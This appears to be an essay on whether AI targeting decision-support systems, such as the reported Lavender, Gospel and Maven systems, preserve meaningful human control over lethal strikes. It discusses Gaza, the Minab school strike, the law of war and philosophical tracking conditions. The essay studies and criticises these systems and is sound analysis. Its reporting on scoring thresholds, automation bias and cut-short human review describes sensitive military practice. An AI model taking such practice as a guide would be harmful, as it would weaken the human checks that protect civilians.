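# Whether AI Decision-Support Systems Can Meet Meaningful Human Control over Lethal Decisions

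## Targeting support systems and the demand for meaningful human control

AI decision-support systems ("support systems") are computer programs that analyse data and give a human decision-maker information, forecasts or recommendations. Armed forces use them for supply, maintenance, war games and targeting, which means choosing people and objects to attack and then attacking them. A support system for targeting may score people by how closely their behaviour resembles that of suspected fighters, rank a list of buildings or propose a weapon for a strike. A person still decides whether to attack. Since 2013 campaigners, scholars and a number of governments have argued that people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, meaning control that leaves them morally responsible for the result. They were mostly concerned with robot weapons. Support systems raise the less familiar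 question of whether a person who approves a machine's recommendation has that kind of control.

### From data to strike

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several published military doctrines into a four-phase targeting cycle. Commanders set the goals, staff identify targets and suitable means of attack, forces carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. In practice the phases overlap and feed back into one another.

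Humans still do most of the first phase, which sets an operation's aims. Blanchard and Bruun regard AI that helps set these aims as more of an aspiration than a fact, although war games that use AI may influence them indirectly.

Software has a much larger part in the second phase. Satellite images, communications and biometric records yield more material than analysts can read, and a support system searches it for correlations. The system can nominate a person as a possible target if their pattern of life resembles that of people the military already suspects, and it can then rank the nominations. Other programs may help estimate the harm a strike would do to nearby civilians, or suggest a munition. One American company has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions, whose training data purportedly includes military doctrine and the law of war. All of these outputs are proposals. Analysts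 are supposed to check them, and a commander with the necessary authority approves or rejects the target.

During the mission, software can follow an approved target, for instance by tracking a mobile phone, and alert operators when the target reaches a given place. People order the attack. Afterwards, a support system may help estimate the damage, and that estimate can shape the next round of targeting.

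Computerised decision aids are decades old. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, using a formula that anyone can inspect and that always gives the same output for the same input. An officer who doubts the result can redo the calculation. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and their users often cannot follow the path from input to output. If an officer doubts a score from one of these systems, they must either go back to the underlying intelligence or take the score on trust.

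Unlike a support system, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it. People decide beforehand what type of object it may attack, and the weapon finds the particular instance. With a support system, a person decides whether to attack each particular target. Blanchard and Bruun explain that an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant will attack the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same error by a support system leads to harm only if a human believes the output and acts on it. The presence of AI does not distinguish the two, since some classifications count landmines, which don't use AI, as autonomous weapons.

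The same hardware can support an operator's decision or replace it, depending on a setting. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target itself. A program that never fires can still influence the person who does, because its ranking of potential targets affects which ones that person sees and attends to. For this reason, Nadibaidze and colleagues caution against the word "support", which presupposes that the software strengthens human judgment, although in some uses it appears to weaken it.

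### Legal rules and the responsibility gap

The law of war binds the people and states that use these systems, whatever the software recommends. Its three most important rules for targeting are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

- Distinction: attackers may direct an attack only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and where there is doubt about a person's status, attackers must presume that the person is a civilian.
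- Proportionality: even against a lawful target, an attack is illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attackers anticipate. The treaty gives no rate of exchange between the two, so someone has to judge.
- Precautions: those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, must choose means and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

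The user of an autonomous weapon makes these assessments before activating it, and the worry is that circumstances will change afterward. With a support system, a human makes the assessment and can check it again at the last moment, but the worry is that they will rely on the system's advice. Blanchard and Bruun ask whether probabilistic advice weakens the case-by-case care that the rules demand, especially given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite available evidence against it. A commander who adopts the software's estimate of civilian presence without checking it has formally carried out a proportionality assessment, but it is far less clear that they have done everything feasible.

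A second concern is who can be blamed. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a "responsibility gap": when an autonomous system causes a wrongful death, it becomes difficult or impossible to hold anyone morally or legally responsible. The programmer did not foresee the case, the commander did not choose the victim, and the machine cannot be held responsible. Criminal responsibility typically requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so politically designating an officer as responsible does not close the gap if that officer lacked them. Punishing the officer anyway would be unfair, and courts might well refuse to do it.

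The gap looks smaller with a support system because a person always gives approval. But that person may not know why the software produced a given name, and many others (designers, data analysts, the staff who set a threshold) will have shaped the output months earlier. Blanchard and Bruun treat as settled that responsibility rests with humans and cannot pass to a machine. They say more study is needed of how support systems affect the practical ability to hold those humans to account.

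### Why presence in the loop fell short

Article 36, a British organisation named after the article of Additional Protocol I on the legal review of new weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the weapons debate. Its principle, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote it, is that "humans not computers and their algorithms should ultimately remain in control" of decisions about lethal force, and so be morally responsible for them. The principle drew wide support, partly because the older requirement that a human stay "in the loop" had proved too easy to satisfy.

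The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude cases in which a person is in the loop but has very little control. One example in the literature is an operator whose whole task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. The operator affects the outcome but has neither the information nor the options to change it for a good reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a person may have real influence over one part of a process but none over another part that matters more morally. A person may also lack the psychological capacity to respond well under the circumstances, or misunderstand what the machine can do.

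Policymakers and engineers had the principle of meaningful human control but no theory of what it required, and proposals for one diverged. Some scholars thought that proper use of NATO's existing targeting procedures would preserve control. Others insisted that a human operator take a "near-time decision" to begin each individual attack. In a strike that begins with a decision-support system, staff can follow the procedure and an officer can approve each target shortly before the weapon is launched. Such a strike would satisfy both proposals, so neither would detect any failure of control in it.

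This also helps to explain why support systems drew so little attention for so long. The diplomatic debate concerned weapons that act without human intervention, and support systems by definition include it. According to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), a program that points out notable objects to a human operator but cannot respond to them itself has only an assistance role. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that the focus on the final step of the targeting process overshadowed uses of AI that may have more influence on who dies. Reports from Ukraine and from Gaza, where Israel reportedly used a system named Lavender, brought support systems onto the agenda. In June 2025, Blanchard and Bruun wrote that there was still no multilateral forum specifically for discussing how to regulate them.

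### Where rule-making stands

States negotiate over autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. In November 2026 a conference of its members ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, after Russia blocked formal negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also cites American opposition. The UN Secretary-General had asked in 2023 for a binding instrument by 2026.

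The coming talks can build on a report with elements for a future instrument, which the convention's Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), had urged states not to weaken or narrow the description, on which all the other provisions depend.

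On a plain reading, support systems fall outside the adopted definition because a human intervenes between the recommendation and the attack. SIPRI had reached the same view of an earlier draft. But the final wording is looser than the drafts. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December working draft, referred to a "functionally integrated combination", while the adopted report refers only to components "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by Aurel Sari, explains the difference with a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated with it, but the two may well operate together. By the same reasoning, analytical software that feeds a targeting cycle might count as part of an autonomous weapon system, but only if the cycle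 includes an autonomous weapon. Software that briefs the crew of an ordinary aircraft would remain outside the definition.

Another clarification supports the opposite conclusion. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair distinguished targets that military personnel "have themselves determined" from a class of targets within which the system makes its own choice. A system that chooses within a class still fits the description. A list that software drafted and a commander approved would presumably count as the personnel's own determination, even if the commander added little to it.

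Governments have also not settled on the standard of control itself. HCSS's *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI* (2025) reports that states in the Geneva group critically examined the term "meaningful human control", and the draft that ThePrint described called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". Before the report was adopted, Turkey stated for the record that it understood such references to create no legal standard beyond existing law.

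The ordinary rules on attacks apply to anyone who uses a support system, and the ICRC has argued that states must also review the legality of support systems that influence how weapons are used. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, describe a new United Nations forum on military AI in general, where governments could address support systems. But no negotiation now under way is likely to establish how much control an approving officer must have over a recommendation.

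### An argument from moral reasons

Philosophers have gone further than diplomats here. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that meaningful human control requires, among other things, that a system "track" the relevant moral reasons, which roughly means that its behaviour responds to them. A moral reason is a consideration that counts morally for or against an action, such as the presence of a child at a target. From this requirement one can build an argument that targeting with support systems fails the standard, even when a human approves every strike:

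1. A targeting process is under meaningful human control only if it tracks the relevant moral reasons.
2. The reason against treating persons as mere numbers is among them.
3. Nothing can track a reason without representing it.
4. Support systems do not represent reasons.
5. So a targeting process that relies on support systems is not under meaningful human control.

In step 2, treating people as mere numbers means deciding about their lives only by scores, counts or error rates, without regard to them as individuals who are owed a justification. This test is hard to meet because better data may help a system avoid children or hospitals, but the decision would still rest only on scores. In steps 3 and 4, representing a reason means having an internal state that stands for a consideration as counting for or against an action. A smoke alarm, for example, reacts to smoke but does not represent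 it as a reason to leave the building.

The premises need different kinds of evidence. The first two are claims about control and morality. Step 3 is a general claim about what responding to a reason requires, so a single counterexample would refute it. Step 4 depends on how particular programs work, so it could be true of a formula for an aircraft's range but false of some later system.

There is also a gap between the premises and the conclusion. Step 4 concerns only the software, while steps 1 and 5 concern the whole targeting process, including analysts, commanders, lawyers and rules. Step 5 therefore assumes that nothing else in the process makes up for what the software lacks. A thermometer doesn't understand why a fever matters, yet a hospital ward that uses one can respond well to its patients' needs because a nurse reads it and knows what to do. In targeting, the human reviewer might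 make up for what the software lacks, and so might limits that commanders set in advance, such as a ban on attacking people in their homes. A support system can shape human judgment more than a thermometer does, though, since it can determine which people the reviewer considers and what the reviewer learns about them.

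## What targeting support systems have done in Gaza and Iran

Most public evidence about support systems in combat comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, and the American air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Officers who used the systems in the Gaza war have described them anonymously and in detail, but the Israeli military disputes much of what they said. American officials have confirmed in general terms that they used AI in the Iran campaign, but the public knows little about its role in any single strike.

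### Gospel and the supply of targets

In November 2023, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an early detailed account of Israel's targeting in Gaza. Seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community told reporters about Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a program that processes surveillance data and recommends places to bomb, including the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, two armed groups in Gaza. A person reviews each target before an attack, although one former officer said the review need not take long.

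The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) publicised Gospel in a statement on 2 November 2023, describing automatic tools that produce targets "at a fast pace" and saying the resulting strikes did minimal damage to non-combatants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the military had once created about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI-assisted "machine" produced 100 a day during the war of May 2021.

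Israel attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in 2023, or about 430 a day, compared with at most about 120 a day in the 51-day war of 2014. Software explains only part of the increase, because the army also widened its definition of a target. It now bombed the homes of junior militants, and half of the targets in the first five days were "power targets", which include residential towers and public buildings. But in earlier wars the air force ran out of worthwhile targets within weeks, and Gospel helped to remove that limit. One member of the division that produces targets said its staff worked from a checklist and their superiors judged them by how many targets they generated.

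### Lavender's scores and thresholds

Gospel marks buildings and Lavender marks people. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relied on six intelligence officers with first-hand experience of AI targeting in the war. They said the program rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely that person was to be a militant.

Human Rights Watch (2024) used a book and a lecture by two officers of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, to infer how such a program probably learns. The developers start with data on people whom the military already links to an armed group. An algorithm finds characteristics those people share, then rates everyone else in the population by how closely they match. The technique is called positive unlabeled learning because only the suspected militants are labelled. The unlabelled group includes both civilians and militants the military has not identified.

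The book, by Yossi Sariel, then the unit's commander, describes a machine very similar to Lavender but does not use that name. In it, the features that could raise a person's rating include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. These features are measurable stand-ins, or proxies, for membership of an armed group, and they are poor ones in wartime. By late November 2023 the United Nations counted 1.7 million displaced people in Gaza, nearly all of whom had recently changed address.

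The choice of training examples can also cause the software to misidentify people. A source who had worked with Lavender's data science team said the examples of "Hamas operatives" included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. An algorithm trained on their communications will tend to pick out other people who communicate like civil servants.

Officers choose the rating above which a person becomes a target. B., a senior officer who used Lavender, said that superiors shouted at his team for more targets, and that on days without any, the team attacked at a lower threshold. People whose scores lay between the old and new thresholds could now be attacked because the army wanted more targets, not because anything about them had changed. At its largest, Lavender's list had about 37,000 people. B. also said that when officers defined a Hamas operative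 more broadly, Lavender flagged police officers and civil defence personnel.

The officers said that Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence or asking why the software had chosen a name. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed wings have no women. This check would catch cases where a militant had passed his phone to his wife but miss those where he had given it to his son or brother, which B. said were the most common mistakes.

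B. nonetheless defended the method, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more "than a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Another source said the army treated mistakes "statistically", which is close to what critics mean when they object to treating people as mere numbers.

Four of the six sources gave the figure of 37,000, while the lowered threshold and the 20 seconds rest mainly on B.'s account. The sources disagree about timing. E., another officer, said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. But the general approval to rely on Lavender reportedly came about two weeks in, and one source described a list that kept growing for weeks. If E. is right, officers may have bombed junior suspects based on Lavender's output alone for only a short time.

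### What "90 percent accurate" can mean

A figure of 90 percent accuracy can reasonably be read in at least two ways, which differ greatly when the people sought are rare. It may mean that 90 percent of the people flagged are militants, in which case 3,700 of 37,000 flagged people would be wrongly identified.

It may instead mean that the system is right about 90 percent of militants and 90 percent of everyone else. If 30,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million people are militants, which matches an Israeli estimate of Hamas's membership, the system correctly flags 27,000 of them. It also wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 2.27 million, or 227,000 people. Only about 11 percent of the 254,000 people flagged are militants.

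| Meaning of "90 percent accurate" | People flagged | Militants among them | Others among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent of flagged people are militants | 37,000 | 33,300 | 3,700 |
| Right about 90 percent of militants and 90 percent of others | 254,000 | 27,000 | 227,000 |

The check the officers described fits the first reading, since staff drew their sample from people Lavender had already selected. On the same assumption about population, Lavender would have wrongly flagged 3,700 of 2.27 million people, or about one non-militant in 600. That would be a low error rate, but it would still put thousands of people on the list by mistake.

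The true error rate may have been higher than 10 percent. The staff checked a sample taken at one threshold, and a lower threshold normally lets in a larger share of mistakes. They also checked for affiliation with Hamas, which is a looser standard than membership of its armed wing, so they may have counted a civil defence worker as a correct match. A 10 percent error rate would also mean that 33,300 names were correct, which is more than the Israeli estimate of 30,000 Hamas members. The difference could be members of Islamic Jihad, whom Lavender was also meant to identify, or it could come from a broad definition of a militant.

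The error rate concerns only the person whom the software names. It leaves out relatives and neighbours who die in the same building.

### Where's Daddy? and the count of civilians

Once officers had a name, they needed a location. They said several programs, including Where's Daddy?, followed thousands of people at once through their phones and sent an alert when a tracked person entered the family home. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, though not its other technical details, and warned that phone location data alone cannot reliably show that a particular person is in a particular house.

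An alert could also be out of date by the time of the strike. +972 Magazine's Lavender report describes a case in which officers located a man at home at 8 p.m. and the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. By then he had moved to another house with his family, and two other families with children were in the building.

Before a strike, officers also needed an estimate of how many civilians would die. In earlier wars, the sources said, intelligence staff took time to verify how many people were in a house. In this war, a program reduced the number of pre-war residents by the share of the neighbourhood's population that had supposedly left. To calculate that share, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, the military divides Gaza into 620 sectors, estimates phone and Wi-Fi use in each, and compares it with the pre-war level. Officers then assume that people left every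 building in a sector at the same rate.

A house with seven registered residents, in a sector where the model indicates that 60 percent have left, therefore comes out as 2.8 people. The officers confirmed that the estimates were sometimes not whole numbers. Any average can produce a fraction, but these estimates were made without anyone checking the house. Families who flee often crowd into other people's homes, which the model could not detect, and one source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it. Power cuts and broken phone networks also cause undercounts, because a person whose phone is dead looks like a person who has left.

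Some independent evidence supports this part of the account. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had apparently published by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website. The data covered the same 620 blocks and included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census.

Officers compared the estimate with a limit their superiors had set. Under the directive "Collateral Damage 5", for example, they could strike any target with five or fewer predicted civilian deaths. Two sources said that in the first weeks the limit for a junior militant was 15 or 20. According to B., it fell from 15 to five after a week and later rose again. For a senior commander, the army sometimes authorised more than 100. An American general who had served in the campaign against Islamic State told a defence magazine in 2021 that his forces' limit for a low-level commander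 was typically zero.

The sources said the army stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior suspects. In many cases it did not learn whether it had killed the intended target, let alone how many others. These strikes therefore could not be used to test either the 90 percent figure or the civilian estimates.

### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF reject the central claims. In a written reply to the Guardian, they denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict who might be one. They called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and said that it is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. They said their directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. They said their procedures also require an assessment of the military advantage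 and expected civilian harm for each target, and that they do not carry out strikes when the expected harm is excessive. They also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Much of the IDF's reply could be true alongside what the officers said. The reply mostly sets out what the rules require, while the officers described what they did under pressure in the first weeks. An army can require an independent examination and its staff can still cut it down to 20 seconds. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the legal blog Opinio Juris that tries to reconcile the two accounts, observes that the IDF do not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

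The statement that no AI system tries to predict who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. He said his staff ranked the results and set the threshold, but stressed that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or a program built on the same technology. The lecture is good evidence that predictive scoring existed, but it cannot show how officers used the scores after October 2023.

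Outside checks have not closed that gap. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. Casualty figures are disputed. An opinion piece in The Forward challenged a Guardian report on the share of civilians among the dead, and suggested that the number of fighters killed might be closer to the 17,000 to 20,000 that Israel has claimed. Even agreed figures would not reveal Lavender's error rate, because they would mix deaths from AI-nominated targets with deaths from ground combat, artillery and ordinary air strikes.

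### Maven in the Iran campaign

The American campaign against Iran relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and supports targeting decisions. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials who said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons for attacking them. *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) also reports official confirmation that AI processed intelligence and helped analysts identify potential targets.

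The role of language models, the technology behind chatbots, is less clear. The National (2026) cites Washington Post and Wall Street Journal reports that the military used tools from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to help plan strikes on Iran. The tools may have summarised intelligence reports, or they may have proposed and ranked targets. The difference matters for human control because a commander given a ranked list starts from the software's choice instead of having to think of the target after reading a summary.

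Völkerrechtsblog calls the speed of target selection unprecedented, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes targeting at greater volume and much higher speed than in earlier conflicts. Speed and volume alone don't establish how carefully people reviewed the targets, because the time available for each target also depends on the number of reviewers.

### The Minab school strike

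Missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in Minab, southern Iran, on the first morning of the campaign. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three missiles struck the compound in rapid succession while 170 to 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. It identifies the weapon that struck the school as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, traced victims by name and family and counted at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Other counts range from 165 to more than 170. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, called the attack the deadliest reported strike of the war.

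The evidence of American responsibility is strong. On 11 March the New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault, possibly because of outdated targeting data. In a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an American official and a second person familiar with the targeting confirmed that the initial inquiry pointed to the American military. According to Airwars, as of June the American government had not formally admitted causing civilian harm and had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.

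A week after the strike, The National wrote that nobody yet knew whether AI had contributed. Semafor's sources later blamed humans. Semafor explained that the Pentagon mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Guard complex at Minab was a fixed site that the military already knew about. Military Times, citing the same former officials, adds that the fault lay in outdated data that people had curated and fed into Maven, but this retells Semafor's reporting and is not independent confirmation. It also quotes the director of a Ukrainian drone company, who blamed the targeting and not the AI but had no inside knowledge of the strike.

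If the former officials are right, no algorithm mistook a school for a barracks. Maven could still have played a part in the strike, because the old data would have passed through it to the people who approved the attack. Software can work as designed and still give a commander an outdated description of a building, which the commander then takes for current intelligence.

Later reports, which come at second hand, suggest that there were warning signs before the strike. InoSMI's *Обо всем знали* (2026) ("They knew about everything"), a Russian state-run site's translation of an article it credits to the Wall Street Journal, describes an analyst's warning about inaccurate data that went unheeded before the strike. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were pressing for the results of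 the inquiry. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays CNN's reporting that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. In September, *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, cited officials involved in the investigation who said American officials knew within hours that their own forces were responsible.

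None of these accounts establishes that an AI system nominated or ranked the school. For the argument from moral reasons, Minab is better evidence about a whole targeting process than about any algorithm. Children in a classroom are an obvious reason not to attack, and neither the people nor the software in the process acted on it. Even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, according to Reuters reporting cited by Semafor.

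## What it takes for a process to track a moral reason

According to the first step of the argument from moral reasons, a targeting process is under meaningful human control only if it tracks the relevant moral reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built this condition from two older theories, one about when people are responsible for their actions and the other about when a true belief counts as knowledge.

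### Guidance control

The theory of responsibility comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza and their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they have "guidance control" over it. This means that the mechanism that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation, must respond to reasons and must be the person's own.

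A person with severe agoraphobia may see someone in the street who needs help and agree that they ought to go out, but be unable to. The mechanism that produces their behaviour does not respond well enough to reasons, so they have an excuse. A brainwashed person lacks the second part of guidance control. Their behaviour may respond to reasons, but those reasons belong to somebody else.

The theory suits decisions that involve machines because a mechanism that responds to reasons could in principle include software, maps and other people. The theory also does not require humans to have a special power to escape cause and effect. If responsibility depended on such a power, handing any part of a decision to software might destroy that responsibility.

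Fischer and Ravizza demand more of a person's ability to recognise reasons than of their ability to act on them. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, illustrate this with the example of someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. To be responsible for the purchase, the buyer must be able to see that a price of $5 million would be a sufficient reason not to buy. The buyer's pattern of recognition must also make sense, so a buyer who sees $5 million as a sufficient reason must see $6 million as one too. But there need be only one possible situation in which the buyer sees such a reason and acts on it, because Fischer and Ravizza think that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to any.

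Todd and Tognazzini think this standard is too loose. They imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably cannot see that your pain is a reason not to slap you. He responds to reasons in general, so he seems to have guidance control, but it seems unfair to blame him for failing to act on a reason he could not recognise. One fix they consider is to require that a person be able to recognise the reason that actually applies, however well they recognise other reasons.

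A targeting process could have the same kind of blind spot. It might respond to hospitals, schools and the number of people in a building, but be unable to respond to the objection that it treats people as mere numbers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's wording seems to exclude this, because they require a response to the moral reasons "relevant in the circumstances". But their guideline for designers requires only that a system track the relevant reasons on a sufficient number of occasions. A defender of the process could therefore reply that one blind spot is tolerable, and whether it is depends on how much the missing reason matters.

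### Nozick's two conditionals

To say what it means to respond to something, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned to the philosopher Robert Nozick. In a text first published in 1981 and later abridged, Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, asks what a true belief needs in order to be knowledge. His answer is that the belief must vary with the truth. For a person who truly believes some statement P, two further conditions must hold:

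- If P were not true, the person would not believe P.
- If P were true, the person would believe P.

The second condition is needed even though P is true and the person believes it. Nozick shows why with a case from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Someone kills a country's dictator, and the newspapers report the death and then falsely deny it. Everyone who hears the denials either believes them or does not know what to think. One person happens to miss them and goes on believing the truth. That person's belief is correct, but they could easily have read the denials and lost it, so we hesitate to call it knowledge.

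Both conditions concern only the situations closest to the actual one. Suppose that Henry, driving through the countryside, sees a barn and believes it is one. If the area is full of papier-mâché copies, he doesn't know that it is a barn, because if it weren't one, it might well be a copy that would fool him. If the only copies are in another country, he may know. Henry's eyesight and the view are the same in both cases, so the same method can track a fact in one place and fail to track it in another.

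Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven replace the believer with a method that a military uses to find something out, for instance whether children are present at a target. Their conditionals then become:

1. If no children were present, the method would not report children.
2. If children were present, the method would report them.

A detector that always reports children meets the second conditional but fails the first, and one that never reports them meets the first but fails the second. If the accounts of outdated data at Minab are right, the process behind that strike failed the second conditional, because its description of the building left out the children.

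A classifier can also give correct answers for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use an example that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin described in 2016, a program that learns to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It sorts new pictures correctly, but it does so by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not. It would label a husky in the snow as a wolf. Nobody could find this fault from its record on ordinary pictures, where the animal and the background go together, so someone has to test it on pictures where they don't.

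Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that probabilistic systems can satisfy the two conditionals, and that in practice people may have to set a reasonable threshold for how much reliability counts as tracking. They add that the threshold depends on the setting. For example, a robot that cares for patients should respond more readily to signs of distress than one that serves customers in a shop.

Such a threshold is hard to apply to a score for membership of an armed group, because reliability can be measured in more than one way. On the more favourable reading of its "90 percent", Lavender would pass a 99 percent threshold for how often it keeps non-militants off its list, but fail the same threshold for how often the people it lists are militants. People on the list would care about the second measure, while people in Gaza who never came near it would care about the first.

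Both of these are also averages over a population, whereas the conditionals are about what would have happened in a particular case if the facts had been different. A high average is good evidence of tracking only if the test included cases where either the real property or its proxy occurs without the other, like the husky in the snow.

Nozick's theory has well-known problems as a definition of knowledge, and Barrington argues that counterexamples are easy to find once one understands the role causation plays in it. The tracking condition does not depend on that definition, because it borrows only the idea that a good method would have given a different answer if the facts had been different. The conditionals also do not specify what happens inside the method, including whether it must represent a reason in order to track it.

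### Facts, reasons and someone who understands

The tracking condition requires a targeting process to track both the morally relevant facts at the target and the human moral reasons that bear on them, and to put those reasons into effect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which the people at a target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, not children. This change in the facts changes what people have reason to do, so the process should change its behaviour too.

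To track a moral reason, a process must both detect the relevant facts and respond to them appropriately, and it can fail at either. A sensor that always detects children does not protect them if the rule for attacking ignores their presence. Even with a humane rule about schools, the system may attack a school that its database lists as part of a barracks.

The process must also be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, so responding well is not enough unless this can be shown and checked. That requirement is hard for a military to meet during a war. An army that stops checking whom its strikes have killed, as the Israeli army reportedly did for junior suspects, gives up one of the main ways to meet it.

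Meaningful human control has a second necessary condition, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and how it may affect the world, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases like that of a driver who was too drunk to control the car when it crashed, but whose responsibility we trace back to the decision to drink.

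Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Programmers may understand a system's limits and assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it properly. The commanders may accept that responsibility but overestimate the system. Tracing then fails because no single person both understands the system and accepts responsibility for its use.

### The software or the whole process

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the tracking condition to the whole system of human operators, technology and the interfaces between them, not just to the software. They say the condition holds however many devices and levels of organisation separate a person from the final effect. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) make this explicit in *Meaningful human control* by restating both conditions for a "human-AI system", in which people and algorithms interact.

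Whether an aircraft's fuel gauge tracks the fuel depends on both the gauge and its readers, so inspecting the gauge alone cannot settle the question. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a gauge that always shows 10 percent more fuel than there is. It tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the error and can correct for it, but not for a new crew that doesn't know.

Whether a process tracks a moral reason also depends on its surroundings. A driverless car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if planners give it a separate lane where it will never meet one. The planners have then responded to cyclists on the car's behalf, even though the car itself is no more responsive to them.

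Support systems can therefore take part in a process that tracks moral reasons even if they do not track any themselves. This reading makes the standard easier for armed forces to meet, but a process does not pass just because it includes a decent person. A commander can respond only to considerations they are aware of. If the software gives a man a score, and the screen shows only that score and a location, facts about him that the score leaves out cannot affect the decision unless somebody looks for them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a civilian parallel in which software scores job applicants from their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer sets a passing score and receives a list of those who reached it, with no explanation. There is a human at the end of this process too, but the employer will probably never learn of a good reason to interview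 someone who scored just below the line.

### Reasons people act on and reasons that hold

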